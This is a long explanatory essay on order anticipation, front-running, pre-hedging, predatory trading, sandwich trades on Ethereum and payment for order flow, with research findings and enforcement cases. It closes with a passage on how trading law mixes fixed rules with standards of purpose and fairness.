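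Some funds hide their orders so that no pattern shows in the order book, but a firm can probe for them. Suppose the best visible bid is $50.00 and the firm sends an order to sell 100 shares at $50.01. If it fills at once, there is probably a hidden buyer, and the firm can start buying. Traders call this pinging, and the SEC puts it in the same category as pattern recognition. The orders are real and the firm accepts the trades that result, so pinging differs from spoofing, the illegal practice of posting orders one intends to cancel. But it is less innocent than watching public trades, because the firm sells the 100 shares only to discover what the fund was trying to conceal.

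A broker that receives the fund's order and buys 20,000 shares for itself first is front-running. *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*, a rule of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, forbids this. FINRA's members and their staff may not trade on material, non-public information about an imminent block trade, generally 10,000 shares or more. Splitting the block into small pieces does not avoid the rule if the whole trade could move the market. The information does not count as public until the broker has completed and reported the entire block.

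In the example, anyone with good software could have spotted the fund's buying by mid-morning. The firm that did spot it was free to act, but the broker could not use the fact that others could see the buying as a defence. The firm could therefore lawfully make a purchase that would be a violation if the broker made it, even at the same moment and with the same effect on the fund.

The rule also has exceptions. A broker may trade ahead of a block to help fill it if the broker minimises any harm to the client, does not put its own interests first and has the client's consent. If the broker sends the client a letter setting out how it will handle orders and the client does not object, FINRA lets the broker treat that as consent. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-52* warns that front-running orders smaller than a block may break other rules.

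Cases under the rule can involve fairly small sums. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* describes a broker who told some customers about other clients' upcoming block trades. The broker earned $127,549 in commissions on the 111 orders those customers placed ahead of the blocks. FINRA found that 35 of the orders had led to worse prices for eleven institutions, costing them about $71,000 in total, or roughly $2,000 per order. The broker accepted an 18-month suspension and a $7,500 fine, and gave up the commissions. The firm in the pension fund example broke no rule, but it cost the fund $4,000 on a single order, about twice that average.

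A distinction based on the source of the information is hard to apply inside a bank that sees both public trades and its clients' orders. A program that learns from both may buy at the right moment, and even its owner may be unable to tell which source prompted the purchase.

### Pre-hedging

Pre-hedging falls between these cases. A dealer, unlike a broker, sells to the client from its own account. Suppose the fund asks a bank to quote a price for all 200,000 shares at once. The bank thinks it will probably win the business, so it buys 20,000 shares before the fund has agreed to the trade.

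The bank can argue that buying early reduces its risk, which lets it offer the fund a better price. But its purchases also push up the market price on which it will base its quote. The fund benefits only if the reduced risk lowers the quote by more than the purchases raise it, and the fund usually can't check this.

The problem grows when a client asks several dealers to compete. If the fund approaches five banks and each buys 20,000 shares, the market has to absorb 100,000 shares of buying before the fund has traded. Four of those banks will then sell the fund nothing. This is why two large trading firms, Jane Street and Susquehanna, have argued that dealers should not pre-hedge when competing for a trade, according to The DESK's *IOSCO sets pre-hedging guard rails, amid calls for ban*. Boris Molls, who heads markets at the manager of BT's £33 billion pension scheme, told the publication's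 sister title that pre-hedging is mostly "just another word for front-running". Molls would accept it only where the client and dealer had agreed in advance exactly what the dealer would do.

Commerzbank and the French bank Natixis countered that clients often hide the full size of their orders and split them into slices to get a price meant for a small trade. A dealer that sells the first slice then loses money as the client's later purchases push up the price. This is a fair complaint about some clients, but it supports more openness on both sides at least as much as it supports trading ahead of clients' orders.

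In a survey of European asset managers, 92% said that pre-hedging could move the price against them, and more than 80% thought dealers should hedge only after winning the trade. Susquehanna, which competes with the banks and wants a ban, paid for the survey, and the pollsters did not disclose how many managers answered. The survey is better evidence that the complaint is common than of how much pre-hedging costs asset managers.

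IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a final report on pre-hedging in November 2025, hoping to make the treatment of the practice more consistent across countries. According to the law firm CMS, IOSCO defines pre-hedging as a dealer trading on its own account after learning of an expected client transaction but before the client has agreed to the terms, to manage the risk of that transaction and with the intention of benefiting the client. IOSCO says dealers should disclose the practice, try to limit its effect on the market, and seek the client's consent at the start of the relationship. It softened the passage on consent after consultation because some relationships had begun long before the report.

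Under this definition, whether a trade counts as pre-hedging depends on the dealer's intention. A bank that buys 20,000 shares to make money from the fund's order isn't pre-hedging. But its trades would look the same as those of a bank that is, so a supervisor has to infer the purpose from records, the size of the hedge and what the client eventually paid.

IOSCO's report is not binding. Linklaters' *IOSCO finalises guidance on pre hedging* explains that each jurisdiction decides whether to apply it. IOSCO told The DESK that it has no power to ban pre-hedging and that, with few exceptions, investors had not asked it to. Hemstedt (2025), in *IOSCO Publishes Report on Pre-Hedging*, still called the practice a grey area. Earlier that year, US courts had overturned the 2017 conviction of Mark Johnson, a former head of trading at HSBC. Hemstedt attributes the reversal largely to uncertainty about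 the rules for managing the risk of large trades.

In currency trading, banks deal directly with large customers. Evans (2019), in *Front-Running and Collusion in Forex Trading*, notes that official investigations and court proceedings had shown that dealers regularly front-ran large orders and that dealers at different banks widely shared customer information. In Evans's model, front-running by one dealer and collusion among several both affect prices across the whole market, so they also affect the customers of honest dealers.

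### Forced sellers

Economists disagree about whether other traders will exploit a large trader's needs or meet them. The best-known pessimistic account, *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005), considers a hedge fund that has to sell, perhaps because its lenders want their money back, while a few other large traders know this.

In their model the price at any moment is

*p* = *μ* − *λ*(*S* − *X*)

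Here *μ* is the asset's expected final value, *S* is the total number of shares and *X* is the number held by large traders. Ordinary long-term investors have to hold the rest, *S* − *X*, and the price they are willing to pay falls by *λ* for each extra share.

Suppose the price is $50.00 and falls by one cent for every 10,000 shares that long-term investors buy. The hedge fund must sell 100,000 shares. If nobody interferes, the price falls to $49.90, and the fund sells at an average of $49.95.

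Now suppose another large trader, the predator, sells 100,000 shares of its own at the same pace. The price falls to $49.80, and both sell at an average of $49.90. When the fund has finished, the predator buys its 100,000 shares back at an average of $49.85, and the price recovers to $49.90. The predator ends with the same number of shares and an extra $5,000, while the fund receives $5,000 less than if it had sold alone. The price also falls twice as far as it would have from the fund's sales alone. This can force other borrowers to sell, which attracts more predators.

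Brunnermeier and Pedersen take this as a warning about how funds value their holdings. The 100,000 shares are worth $5,000,000 on paper, $4,995,000 in a quiet sale and $4,990,000 once other traders know the fund is desperate. A risk manager who estimates selling costs from normal days will underestimate them for the days when the fund has to sell.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's standard example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. *Business Week* later alleged that Goldman Sachs and other firms that traded with the fund had sold the same assets it needed to sell. They also cite a study by Cai, who found that floor traders in Chicago had exploited knowledge of the fund's positions in bond futures. A fund in trouble may even be unable to ask for a temporary loan, because asking reveals that it needs one. Brunnermeier and Pedersen see this risk as a reason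 not to require very detailed disclosure.

The model depends heavily on the assumptions that predators have limited money and that long-term investors never try to profit from the swing by buying at $49.80 and selling at $49.90. In the model, predation is profitable when the market is illiquid and the forced sale is large compared with what the other big traders could buy. It is worst when there are few predators, because a larger number would compete to buy back first and so stop the price from falling as far.

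### Sunshine trading and back-running

The opposite approach is sunshine trading, in which a trader announces a large order beforehand. The standard account is Admati and Pfleiderer's *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (1991). Suppose a pension fund says it will sell on Thursday to pay its pensioners. In the earlier formula for half the spread, *h* = *pJ*, *p* is the chance that the trader knows more than the market makers do. The fund is telling them that *p* is close to zero for its order, so they can quote it a better price. Other buyers also have time to get their money ready.

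An announcement works only if others believe it, so it suits index funds and other traders with a visible, mechanical reason to trade. It may also hurt traders who cannot make a believable announcement. If traders without private information identify themselves, the rest are more likely to have it, and market makers may charge them more.

An informed investor faces a different problem. *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2016) models an investor who has researched a company and buys its shares in two stages. Another trader, the back-runner, has done no research but observes a rough signal of the investor's first purchase after it has gone through. The back-runner infers that the shares are probably underpriced and competes with the investor to buy them in the second stage.

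If the signal is accurate, the investor defends itself by making its first order partly random, sometimes buying less than it wants. The share price then takes longer to reflect what the investor knows. If the signal is noisy, the investor has less to fear and can trade without randomising. In the published version, Yang and Zhu (2020) report that a more accurate signal can leave the back-runner worse off and the investor better off, because it changes how the investor trades.

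This complicates the usual defence of order anticipation, that it helps prices reflect information. Once an informed investor starts buying, a back-runner does push the price in the right direction. But informed investors know this will happen and hide their trading more, and they may do less research if they expect to lose much of the reward for it.

### What researchers have found

*Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (Hirschey, 2021) used Nasdaq data from 2009 that identified the trades of individual high-frequency firms. When these firms bought aggressively, other investors tended to buy aggressively soon afterwards, and the same held for selling. The pattern was stronger when other investors seemed to be in a hurry. Hirschey tested whether the firms were just reacting faster to the same news and concluded that this did not explain the result. The study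 is good evidence that some firms predict order flow, but weaker evidence about how much this costs other investors, because buying first raises the next buyer's price only to the extent that it moves the market.

Van Kervel and Menkveld's *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (2019) matches nearly 6,000 orders from four big institutional investors in Swedish stocks with the trades of high-frequency firms. At first the fast firms traded against the orders, selling to an institution that was buying, as a market maker would. Later in an order, they tended to switch sides and buy alongside the institution, mainly when it turned out to be well informed. That looks more like Yang and Zhu's back-running than Brunnermeier and Pedersen's predation, in which the predator sells alongside its victim from the start.

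*High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) studies something close to an experiment. In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging firms according to how many messages they sent, which discouraged high-frequency trading. Spreads then widened, making small trades more expensive, but large institutional orders, especially informed ones, moved prices less than before. Fast traders therefore seem to have been lowering costs for small, uninformed trades and raising them for large, informed ones. Of the four studies, this one comes nearest to measuring what the pension fund in the example would save, but a message fee affects all of a fast firm's activities, not just its anticipation of orders.

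In *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality around Predictable Trades* (2016), Bessembinder and three colleagues looked for predatory trading against the United States Oil Fund, which tracks the price of crude oil by holding futures contracts. Each month the fund has to sell the contracts that are about to expire and buy later ones. It publishes the dates in advance, which ought to make it easy to prey on. Using records of individual trading accounts, the researchers found that on the days when the fund traded, spreads were narrower, more orders stood in the book, and more accounts supplied liquidity. They found little sign that traders were systematically preying on the fund.

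These results conflict less than they appear to. Other traders knew that the oil fund's trades contained no information about oil, so they could take the opposite side without fear of losing to someone better informed. Crude oil futures are also very actively traded, and prices recover quickly after a large order. The Swedish and Canadian institutions were hiding their orders, and some of them had information that other traders lacked. A fast firm that keeps selling to an informed buyer loses money, so it has a reason to start buying instead, even if the buyer is not desperate.

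Hirschey explains in the introduction to his paper that the effect on prices depends on why the investor is trading. Buying ahead of an informed investor moves the price towards what the shares are worth, while buying ahead of someone who merely needs to trade pushes it away temporarily. The investor pays more in both cases.

None of the four studies observed the case that Brunnermeier and Pedersen had in mind, in which a few rivals know that a seller is in distress, so they provide little evidence about it. The evidence does suggest that critics are wrong to treat all anticipation as predatory, and that its costs fall mainly on large investors who have done their own research. Those investors can protect themselves by randomising their orders, trading more slowly or using private venues, though each of these precautions is itself costly.

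### Sandwich trades on a public blockchain

On Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions kept by thousands of computers, traders can sometimes read other people's orders in advance rather than infer them. Many transactions wait in a public queue before they take effect. The computers that add transactions to the ledger, called validators, can also influence their sequence, and traders pay to have their own transactions put in a particular position.

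The best-known way to exploit this is a sandwich trade. Many users swap cryptocurrencies through a pool run by a program, which sets the price so that the amounts of the two assets in the pool, multiplied together, stay constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $2,000,000, and a user sends in $20,000. Ignoring fees, the user should get 9.90 tokens. A bot sees the order waiting and arranges three trades in a row:

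1. The bot buys 9.90 tokens for $20,000, which raises the price.
2. The user's $20,000 now buys only 9.71 tokens, and raises the price further.
3. The bot sells its 9.90 tokens back for about $20,396.

The bot makes $396, and the user receives 0.19 fewer tokens, worth the same amount at the new price. Users can cap the loss by setting the worst price they will accept, or they can send orders through a private channel. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Block Ordering Can Reward Searchers and Cut Swap Output* (2026) describes another remedy, MEV-Share, which by default returns 90% of certain profits from transaction ordering but does not guarantee any payment.

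Sandwich trading is the clearest example of predation so far, judged by the three questions applied to every strategy here. The user loses exactly what the bot gains and gets nothing in return, since the order would have gone through without the bot, at a better price. The bot also risks very little, because it arranges for all three trades to happen together or not at all.

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, targeted the sandwich bots themselves. They ran validators and offered trades as bait, then exploited a bug in MEV-Boost, software that most validators use, to see the bots' trades early and rearrange them. The bots were meant to resell the tokens they bought at once, but the brothers left them holding tokens that were nearly worthless. The brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds.

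Federal prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related crimes in May 2024, and the jury deadlocked in late 2025. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported in *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, and Clarke found that prosecutors had not proved one. She added that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". An acquittal after a hung jury is ordinarily final because double jeopardy bars the government from appealing.

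*Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes Clarke's remark that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of the software's design. Clarke thought that frustrating the design's spirit was not enough for fraud on a network with no terms of use, and expressly declined to decide whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral". Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, had worried that a conviction would let the government invent a code of conduct for validators after the fact.

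The ruling does not make sandwich trading lawful everywhere, or even settle whether the brothers broke a law they were not charged with breaking. It also depends on there being no market rules, and that may change. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 143* (2026) lists new British rules on market abuse in cryptoassets that take effect on 25 October 2027.

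## Payment for order flow: brokers paid for where they send orders

In payment for order flow, a wholesaler pays the broker that a customer hired to get a good price. A sandwich bot and its victim, by contrast, are strangers, as are a sniper and the market maker whose quote it takes.

### Why a retail order is worth paying for

Suppose the best bid on any exchange is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.04, so the shares are worth about $20.02. A market maker on an exchange earns two cents a share from an ordinary customer, and it may need all of that to break even. If one exchange order in five comes from someone who knows the price is about to move by ten cents, the earlier formula *h* = *pJ* gives a break-even half-spread of two cents.

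Few retail orders are well informed. If only one in twenty is, a wholesaler that trades only with retail investors breaks even with a markup of half a cent a share. It could sell at $20.025 without losing money, while the price on the exchanges is $20.04. The wholesaler, the broker and the customer can split the difference of 1.5 cents a share, or $1.50 on an order for 100 shares. The customer's part is called price improvement, the amount by which the trade beats the best public quote. The broker's part is payment for order flow, and the wholesaler keeps the rest.

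A market maker on an exchange cannot match this offer because it can't tell small investors' orders from those of fast trading firms, as TD Securities' *Quantifying impact of retail off-exchange trading on U.S. equity market spreads* explains. *Do Investors Save When Market Makers Pay?* (Adams, Kasten and Kelley, 2021) found that retail trades cost less off the exchanges than comparable trades on them, mainly because retail investors are uninformed.

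Some wholesalers pay brokers a fixed rate per share, and others pay a percentage of the spread. TradeStation (2026), a US broker, reports in its required disclosure for the second quarter of 2026 that the wholesaler G1 Execution Services pays it 12% of the spread on nearly all marketable orders. For 100 shares with a four-cent spread, that would be 48 cents.

### Two wholesalers bid for 100 shares

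Suppose a customer wants to buy 100 shares at these quotes, and the broker can choose between two wholesalers. Wholesaler A fills the order at $20.035 and pays the broker 20 cents. Wholesaler B fills it at $20.030 and pays nothing.

| | Wholesaler A | Wholesaler B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $2,003.50 | $2,003.00 |
| Customer's price improvement | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Payment to the broker | $0.20 | $0.00 |
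| Wholesaler's expected profit | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| Total divided | $1.50 | $1.50 |

Choosing A costs the customer 50 cents and earns the broker 20 cents. The wholesaler keeps the other 30 cents as extra profit. The customer's loss therefore can't be reliably judged from the size of the payment.

The customer still paid less than on an exchange, where the shares would have cost $2,004. The broker can therefore truthfully claim to have beaten the public price, even though the customer is right to complain of paying 50 cents too much. Much of the argument over payment for order flow is about which comparison matters.

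Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) note in *Who Is Minding the Store?* that a broker usually receives the same rate from every wholesaler it uses, so the payments give it no reason to prefer one over another. The conflict of interest arises earlier, when the broker negotiates that rate. A higher rate leaves the wholesalers less money for price improvement, so every customer's order gets a slightly worse price.

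### The duty a broker owes

A broker acts for its customer, and the law of agency requires it to be loyal. But the broker decides how hard to push for price improvement, which benefits the customer, and for payment for order flow, which benefits the broker. A customer's loss of 50 cents through a broker can therefore be more objectionable than a market maker's loss of $30 to a sniper. The market maker expected snipers and set its prices to cover them, while the customer had left the search for a good price to the firm that took the payment.

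Citadel, now one of the largest wholesalers, told the SEC in 2004 that payment for order flow "creates serious conflicts of interest and should be banned".

A broker might take the payments and still insist on excellent prices for its customers, so the conflict of interest does not prove that customers lose money. Ordinary market data can't show whether they do, because the data don't include which broker sent an order or what price the same order would have got elsewhere.

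### Sending the same order to six accounts

Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, avoided this problem by becoming customers. The five economists opened six accounts at five brokers and sent the same orders to them at the same time. Between December 2021 and June 2022 they placed about 85,000 market orders worth $16 million. Most were for about $100 of stock, which they sold roughly half an hour after buying. They spread the trades over the day and shuffled the sequence in which the brokers received them.

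On average, all six accounts got better prices than the public quotes, but the size of the improvement varied widely. In the table, a price improvement of 50% would mean trading at the midpoint between the bid and ask, which makes the trade free before commissions. The last column excludes commissions, which only the Interactive Brokers Pro account charged.

| Account | Price improvement, as a share of the spread | Payment to the broker, cents per share | Cost of buying and selling |
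|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 47.2% | 0.099 | 0.07% |
| E*Trade | 36.1% | 0.180 | 0.20% |
| Fidelity | 35.8% | none | 0.23% |
| Robinhood | 26.8% | 0.215 | 0.31% |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 19.5% | not available | 0.44% |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 18.8% | none | 0.46% |

The payments explain little of the difference in prices between brokers. Fidelity took no payments and got about the same prices as E*Trade, which took them. Interactive Brokers took none on its Pro account, which got the worst prices of all. Robinhood received 0.116 cents a share more than TD Ameritrade, but its customers got 3.4 cents a share less price improvement, almost thirty times the difference in payments.

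Schwarz and colleagues obtained the routing records for their own trades and found that the same wholesaler gave TD Ameritrade's customers much better prices than Robinhood's for identical orders, so brokers' use of different wholesalers does not explain the differences either. They tentatively attribute the gap to adverse selection at the level of the whole broker. Some brokers' customers may be better informed, or may tend to buy the same stock at the same moment, which leaves the wholesaler holding a position that is hard to unwind. The researchers could not observe this directly, but price improvement varied about as much with the balance of off-exchange buying and selling in the minute around each trade as it did between brokers.

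In *Payment for Order Flow and Price Improvement*, Levy, then a doctoral student at Wharton, describes a similar trial and blames the payments for worse prices. Levy traded random stocks at random times through TD Ameritrade, Robinhood and a third broker that sent orders directly to the market. The trading firm Susquehanna paid TD Ameritrade 10 cents per hundred shares and filled its orders at the midpoint. Susquehanna paid Robinhood 75 cents per hundred shares and, by Levy's calculation, which accounted for the prices actually available on exchanges, gave Robinhood's customers no price improvement.

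The two results can be reconciled. A difference of 65 cents per hundred shares, or 0.65 cents a share, is more than half the spread in a stock with a one-cent spread, so a payment of that size could easily use up all the price improvement. The same payment would hardly matter at the larger experiment's average spread of 17 cents. Levy's figures also come from one wholesaler and a trial of about 1,000 trades. The larger experiment is better evidence about the typical stock, while Levy's trial shows what can happen when a broker negotiates a high payment for itself.

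Levy's direct orders beat the national best price by 4 basis points on average, with no wholesaler involved. That price leaves out hidden orders and, at the time of the trial, left out most offers of fewer than 100 shares, so better prices are often available. Earlier research had put price improvement at 5 to 9 basis points, but Levy calculates that the real benefit of using a wholesaler is only 1 to 5. Trading at the midpoint or better is a stricter test. More than 75% of TD Ameritrade orders met it, compared with roughly 20% of direct orders and 25% of Robinhood orders. The difference between Robinhood and direct orders was not statistically significant.

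### Brokers that don't shop around

Brokers may cost their customers more by failing to compare wholesalers than by accepting payment from them. Huang, Jorion and colleagues extended the experiment to about 150,000 trades, ending in May 2023, and compared the prices each broker got from different wholesalers. The gap between the cheapest and most expensive wholesaler ranged from 42% to 151% of the broker's average cost, and expensive wholesalers tended to stay expensive.

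About two-thirds of the brokers sent each wholesaler a nearly fixed percentage of their orders, even when prices differed. They even tended to send more orders to the more expensive wholesalers. The researchers calculated that a broker would cut this cost by 34% on average by sending every order to the previous month's cheapest wholesaler. When a new wholesaler, Jane Street, began competing for Robinhood's orders in early 2022, the existing ones cut their charges by 14%.

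These trades were tiny, and brokers may watch larger orders more closely. Using data volunteered by three brokers, Ernst and other economists found that brokers did respond to prices. But Huang and colleagues suspect that brokers willing to share their data are the more attentive ones. The savings calculation also assumes that a wholesaler would keep the same prices after winning all of a broker's orders.

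A broker is paid the same whichever wholesaler it picks, so the payments cannot explain this inertia, and banning them would not fix it. A simpler explanation is that the customer, not the broker, loses money on a bad price.

The InvestmentNews headline *Free trading costs retail investors $34 billion a year, study says* is misleading about the first experiment. The $34 billion is an estimate of what investors would save if the best of the five brokers handled their orders instead of the fourth best. It measures the difference between brokers, not the cost of free trading or of payment for order flow, and it extrapolates from orders of about $100 to all retail trading.

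### What customers get in return

Defenders of the practice say it paid for the end of commissions. Robinhood launched commission-free trading in 2015, and most other US retail brokers followed in late 2019. Small investors saved a lot. At $5 a trade, buying and selling $100 of stock used to cost $10 in commission. In the Schwarz experiment, the same two trades cost between 7 and 46 cents, depending on the broker.

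The saving shrinks as orders grow, because a commission is a flat fee while the loss from a worse price increases with every share. In the 100-share example, a customer of a free broker that uses wholesaler A loses 50 cents but avoids a $5 commission. At 1,000 shares the two amounts are equal, and on larger orders the customer would do better to pay the commission and trade with B.

That comparison made sense in 2018, but it is much weaker now that customers can choose among several free brokers, some of which get far better prices than others. Free trading also doesn't depend on the payments, at least at a big firm. Fidelity charged no commission in the experiment and took no payments for stock orders. The case for the payments is stronger for newcomers. They made up more than 80% of Robinhood's revenue in its first year or so, and without them it might not have been able to force older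 brokers to cut their fees.

The other defence is that wholesalers give retail customers better prices than exchanges do. The experiments mostly support this, although Levy's results suggest that the usual figures exaggerate the benefit and that some brokers' customers may get none. Axios' *Payment for order flow isn't so bad, analysis finds* (2021) reports that Kothari and So of MIT found better price improvement for Robinhood's customers than for institutional investors, but Robinhood had commissioned and paid for their paper. The comparison is also not very useful to a Robinhood customer, because institutions' orders are harder to fill and the customer needs to know how another broker would have handled the same order.

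The defence of payment for order flow is weakest for options. Ernst and Spatt (2022), in *Payment for Order Flow And Asset Choice*, found that payments were small in stocks but large in options, where retail customers got less favourable prices. A broker therefore has a reason to steer customers towards options, which are riskier for a beginner. Ernst and Spatt's overview, *Payment for Order Flow* (2023), suggests capping the payments, rather than banning them, to narrow the gap in payments between stocks and options. The evidence on options is still disputed. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Empirical Research on U.S. Retail Options Markets* criticises a 2025 study by Huang and others that linked higher payments to less price improvement on options trades.

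### Prices for everyone else

When wholesalers take the retail orders, exchanges get a riskier mix. Suppose 40 of every 100 orders come from retail investors and 60 from everyone else, and that, as before, one in twenty retail orders and one in five of the others are well informed. If all 100 went to an exchange, 14 would be well informed, and a market maker would break even at 1.4 cents a share instead of two. The public spread would then be 2.8 cents instead of four.

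Pension funds and other large investors would gain 0.6 cents a share if retail orders were mixed with everyone else's. Retail customers whose broker uses wholesaler A pay 1.5 cents over the value of the stock, so they would gain slightly, while wholesaler B's customers pay one cent and would lose. In this example, adverse selection costs an average of 1.4 cents a share whether or not the orders are separated. Separating them moves the cost from retail investors to everyone else, and lets wholesalers and brokers keep some of the difference. Many of the people who save on their own trades also have pensions, so they lose part of that saving through their pension funds.

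The example also shows a weakness in price improvement as a measure. Wholesalers and brokers measure their prices against the public spread, and that spread is wider partly because retail orders are missing from the exchanges. A wholesaler can beat a quote of $20.04 that would have been $20.034 if retail orders had gone to the exchanges.

The direction of the effect has some support beyond the arithmetic. Schwarz and colleagues cite a model by Parlour and Rajan in which spreads widen by more than enough to offset the payments, and experiments by Bloomfield and O'Hara in which spreads grew as more orders went to favoured dealers. Better Markets (2022) also argues that keeping retail orders off the exchanges makes public prices less informative. But the models and experiments are heavily simplified, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many cents today's separation of retail orders from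 the exchanges adds to the spread on a given stock.

### Best execution and how regulators enforce it

US law deals with the broker's conflict of interest mainly through the duty of best execution. FINRA's Rule 5310 requires a broker to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market. The broker doesn't have to get the best price on every order. It may instead carry out "regular and rigorous" reviews of each security and type of order at least once a quarter. It must compare the prices it gets with those available from venues it doesn't use. If it finds a material difference, it must change its routing or justify keeping it.

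One order sent to wholesaler A would therefore not break the rule. But if quarterly reviews kept showing that B was half a cent cheaper, the broker would need a good reason to keep using A, and the 20 cents would not count as one. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) repeats that brokers may not consider such payments when they judge the quality of a market. Levy points out, however, that the rule's wording is vague and it is unclear whether the large differences between brokers violate it.

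Robinhood is the best-known case. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), wholesalers told the company in 2016 that higher payments would leave less money for its customers. At least one explained that large brokers typically got 80 percent as price improvement for their customers and 20 percent as payments for themselves. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse, explicitly offering to accept worse prices for its customers in return for more money. When one wholesaler later refused to keep paying the high rate, Robinhood stopped sending it orders.

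Robinhood also had software that sent each order to the wholesaler with the best recent record of price improvement in that stock. But the company limited the choice to wholesalers that had agreed to pay the high rate, so the software could work perfectly and still get poor prices.

Robinhood's best execution committee met every month but did not compare the company's prices with other brokers' until October 2018. That month, Robinhood said on its website that its execution quality matched or beat that of other major brokers, although its staff had begun to find that it was worse on most measures. Earlier, it had left payments for order flow out of its public explanation of how it made money and had told customer service staff to avoid the subject. The SEC calculated that some customers' orders lost $34.1 million between October 2016 and June 2019, even after allowing for the $5 commissions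 those customers would have paid elsewhere. Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC found that Robinhood had misled customers about the payments and the prices, and had failed to review those prices properly. It did not treat the 20/80 split as illegal in itself. A broker that made the same deal, disclosed it and reviewed its prices thoroughly would have been in a much stronger legal position, though it would have struggled to explain why it kept the deal once the reviews showed how much it cost customers.

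More recent cases also concern the reviews. In July 2026 FINRA accepted a settlement with tastytrade, a Chicago broker that had sent all its customers' stock orders to five market makers, each of which paid for them. Its committee met every quarter but looked only at the prices from those five. FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent No. 2017056224801* covers January 2020 to January 2023, including more than 8.8 million orders from 2020 to 2022. The broker agreed to a censure and an $850,000 fine, again without admitting or denying the findings. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Hits Goldman's Folio With $1.3M Fine* (2026) reported that earlier in the year FINRA had fined Folio Investments, a Goldman Sachs business, $1.3 million for routing nearly all its orders to three market makers without a proper comparison.

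FINRA found that tastytrade had not checked whether its customers received worse prices, but it did not find that they had. This helps explain the modest fine of about 10 cents an order. The orders covered 1.7 billion shares. Wholesalers would have paid about $1.7 million to $3.7 million for them at the rates that Schwarz and his co-authors recorded for other brokers, between 0.1 and 0.2 cents a share. If tastytrade's rates were similar, a firm that cared only about penalties would have had little reason to change.

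Best execution will matter more if the SEC abolishes the trade-through rule. In a notice, FINRA asked for comments by September 2026 on how to update its guidance. Its questions included whether brokers use AI to decide where to send orders and whether they need specific guidance on it. FINRA's existing rules apply to AI tools as they do to any other technology.

### Where the payments are legal

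In the United States, a broker may accept payment for order flow if it discloses the arrangement and does not let it interfere with best execution. SEC Rule 606 requires brokers to report quarterly where they send orders and what they receive. Tastytrade's *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026), for instance, lists payments for each venue and type of order, in dollars and in cents per hundred shares. Customers can see from these reports what their broker earned, but not what price they would have got from another broker.

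In 2022 the SEC proposed four changes to stock market structure. One would have made wholesalers compete in an auction for many individual retail orders. In the 100-share example, B would have outbid A, and a third firm might have offered $20.028. Another would have created the SEC's own best-execution rule, with stricter requirements for brokers that take payments. The agency withdrew both in 2025. It had adopted a third in 2024, which extends execution-quality reports to larger retail brokers and to orders of fewer than 100 shares. That should help customers compare brokers, though Huang and colleagues note that the reports will not show how each wholesaler treats each broker.

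The United Kingdom banned payment for order flow before the European Union did. Better Markets, which wants the United States to do the same, says that Australia also has a ban and that these bans have had no adverse consequences.

The EU ban took effect on 28 March 2024. Article 39a of the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation bans the payments for orders from retail clients and from clients who have chosen to be treated as professionals, according to JD Supra's *How does revised MiFIR address PFOF?* (2024). As PayTechLaw's *The PFOF ban comes into force* explains, EU legislators concluded that a broker paid for routing will tend to choose the venue that pays most, and that managing this conflict could not resolve it. Germany, where several app-based brokers relied on the payments, used a transitional exemption until 30 June 2026, so the ban has applied there since 1 July (dates from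 Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin outlines key dos and don'ts for neobrokers after the PFOF ban*, 2026).

Three weeks later BaFin, the German regulator, published guidance on what brokers may do instead. Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, of PwC's German legal arm, report that BaFin names three arrangements it regards as impermissible ways round the ban, and that it looks at the economic substance of an arrangement. A broker therefore can't make a payment acceptable just by renaming it.

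The German ban should eventually make it possible to test the claim that cheap trading depends on these payments. Trade Republic, one of the largest app-based brokers, rebuilt its service when the exemption ended. *Trade Republic baut nach EU-Verbot sein Angebot um* (ntv, 2026) reports that it now offers access to 30 exchanges worldwide, and *Trade Republic Responds to the PFOF Shutdown and Reinventing Itself* (Nemitz, 2026) describes a new system that automatically looks for the best price across several of them. A fair test would compare what customers pay in total, including fees and the prices of their trades, before and after July 2026.

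## Where the law draws the line between hard trading and manipulation

Germany bans payment for order flow, and its regulator judges arrangements by their economic substance. A program could check whether a broker took a payment, but the broker also has to consider what the ban is for. Much of trading law combines checkable facts with this kind of judgment. An instruction to "follow the letter of the law" would settle many of a trading agent's decisions, but some of the most important rules make legality depend on a trader's purpose or on fairness.

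### Fixed rules and open standards

Rule 105 of the SEC's Regulation M applies to short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. An investor who sells a company's shares short in the five business days before the company prices a new share offering generally may not buy shares in that offering. The rule applies whatever the investor's reasons, so an agent could comply by checking a calendar and a list of its own trades.

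At the other extreme, FINRA's Rule 2010 requires brokers to observe "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade". FINRA can use it against unethical or bad-faith conduct that no other rule mentions, without proving an intent to deceive. It has disciplined brokers for signing a customer's name on a form even when the customer had agreed.

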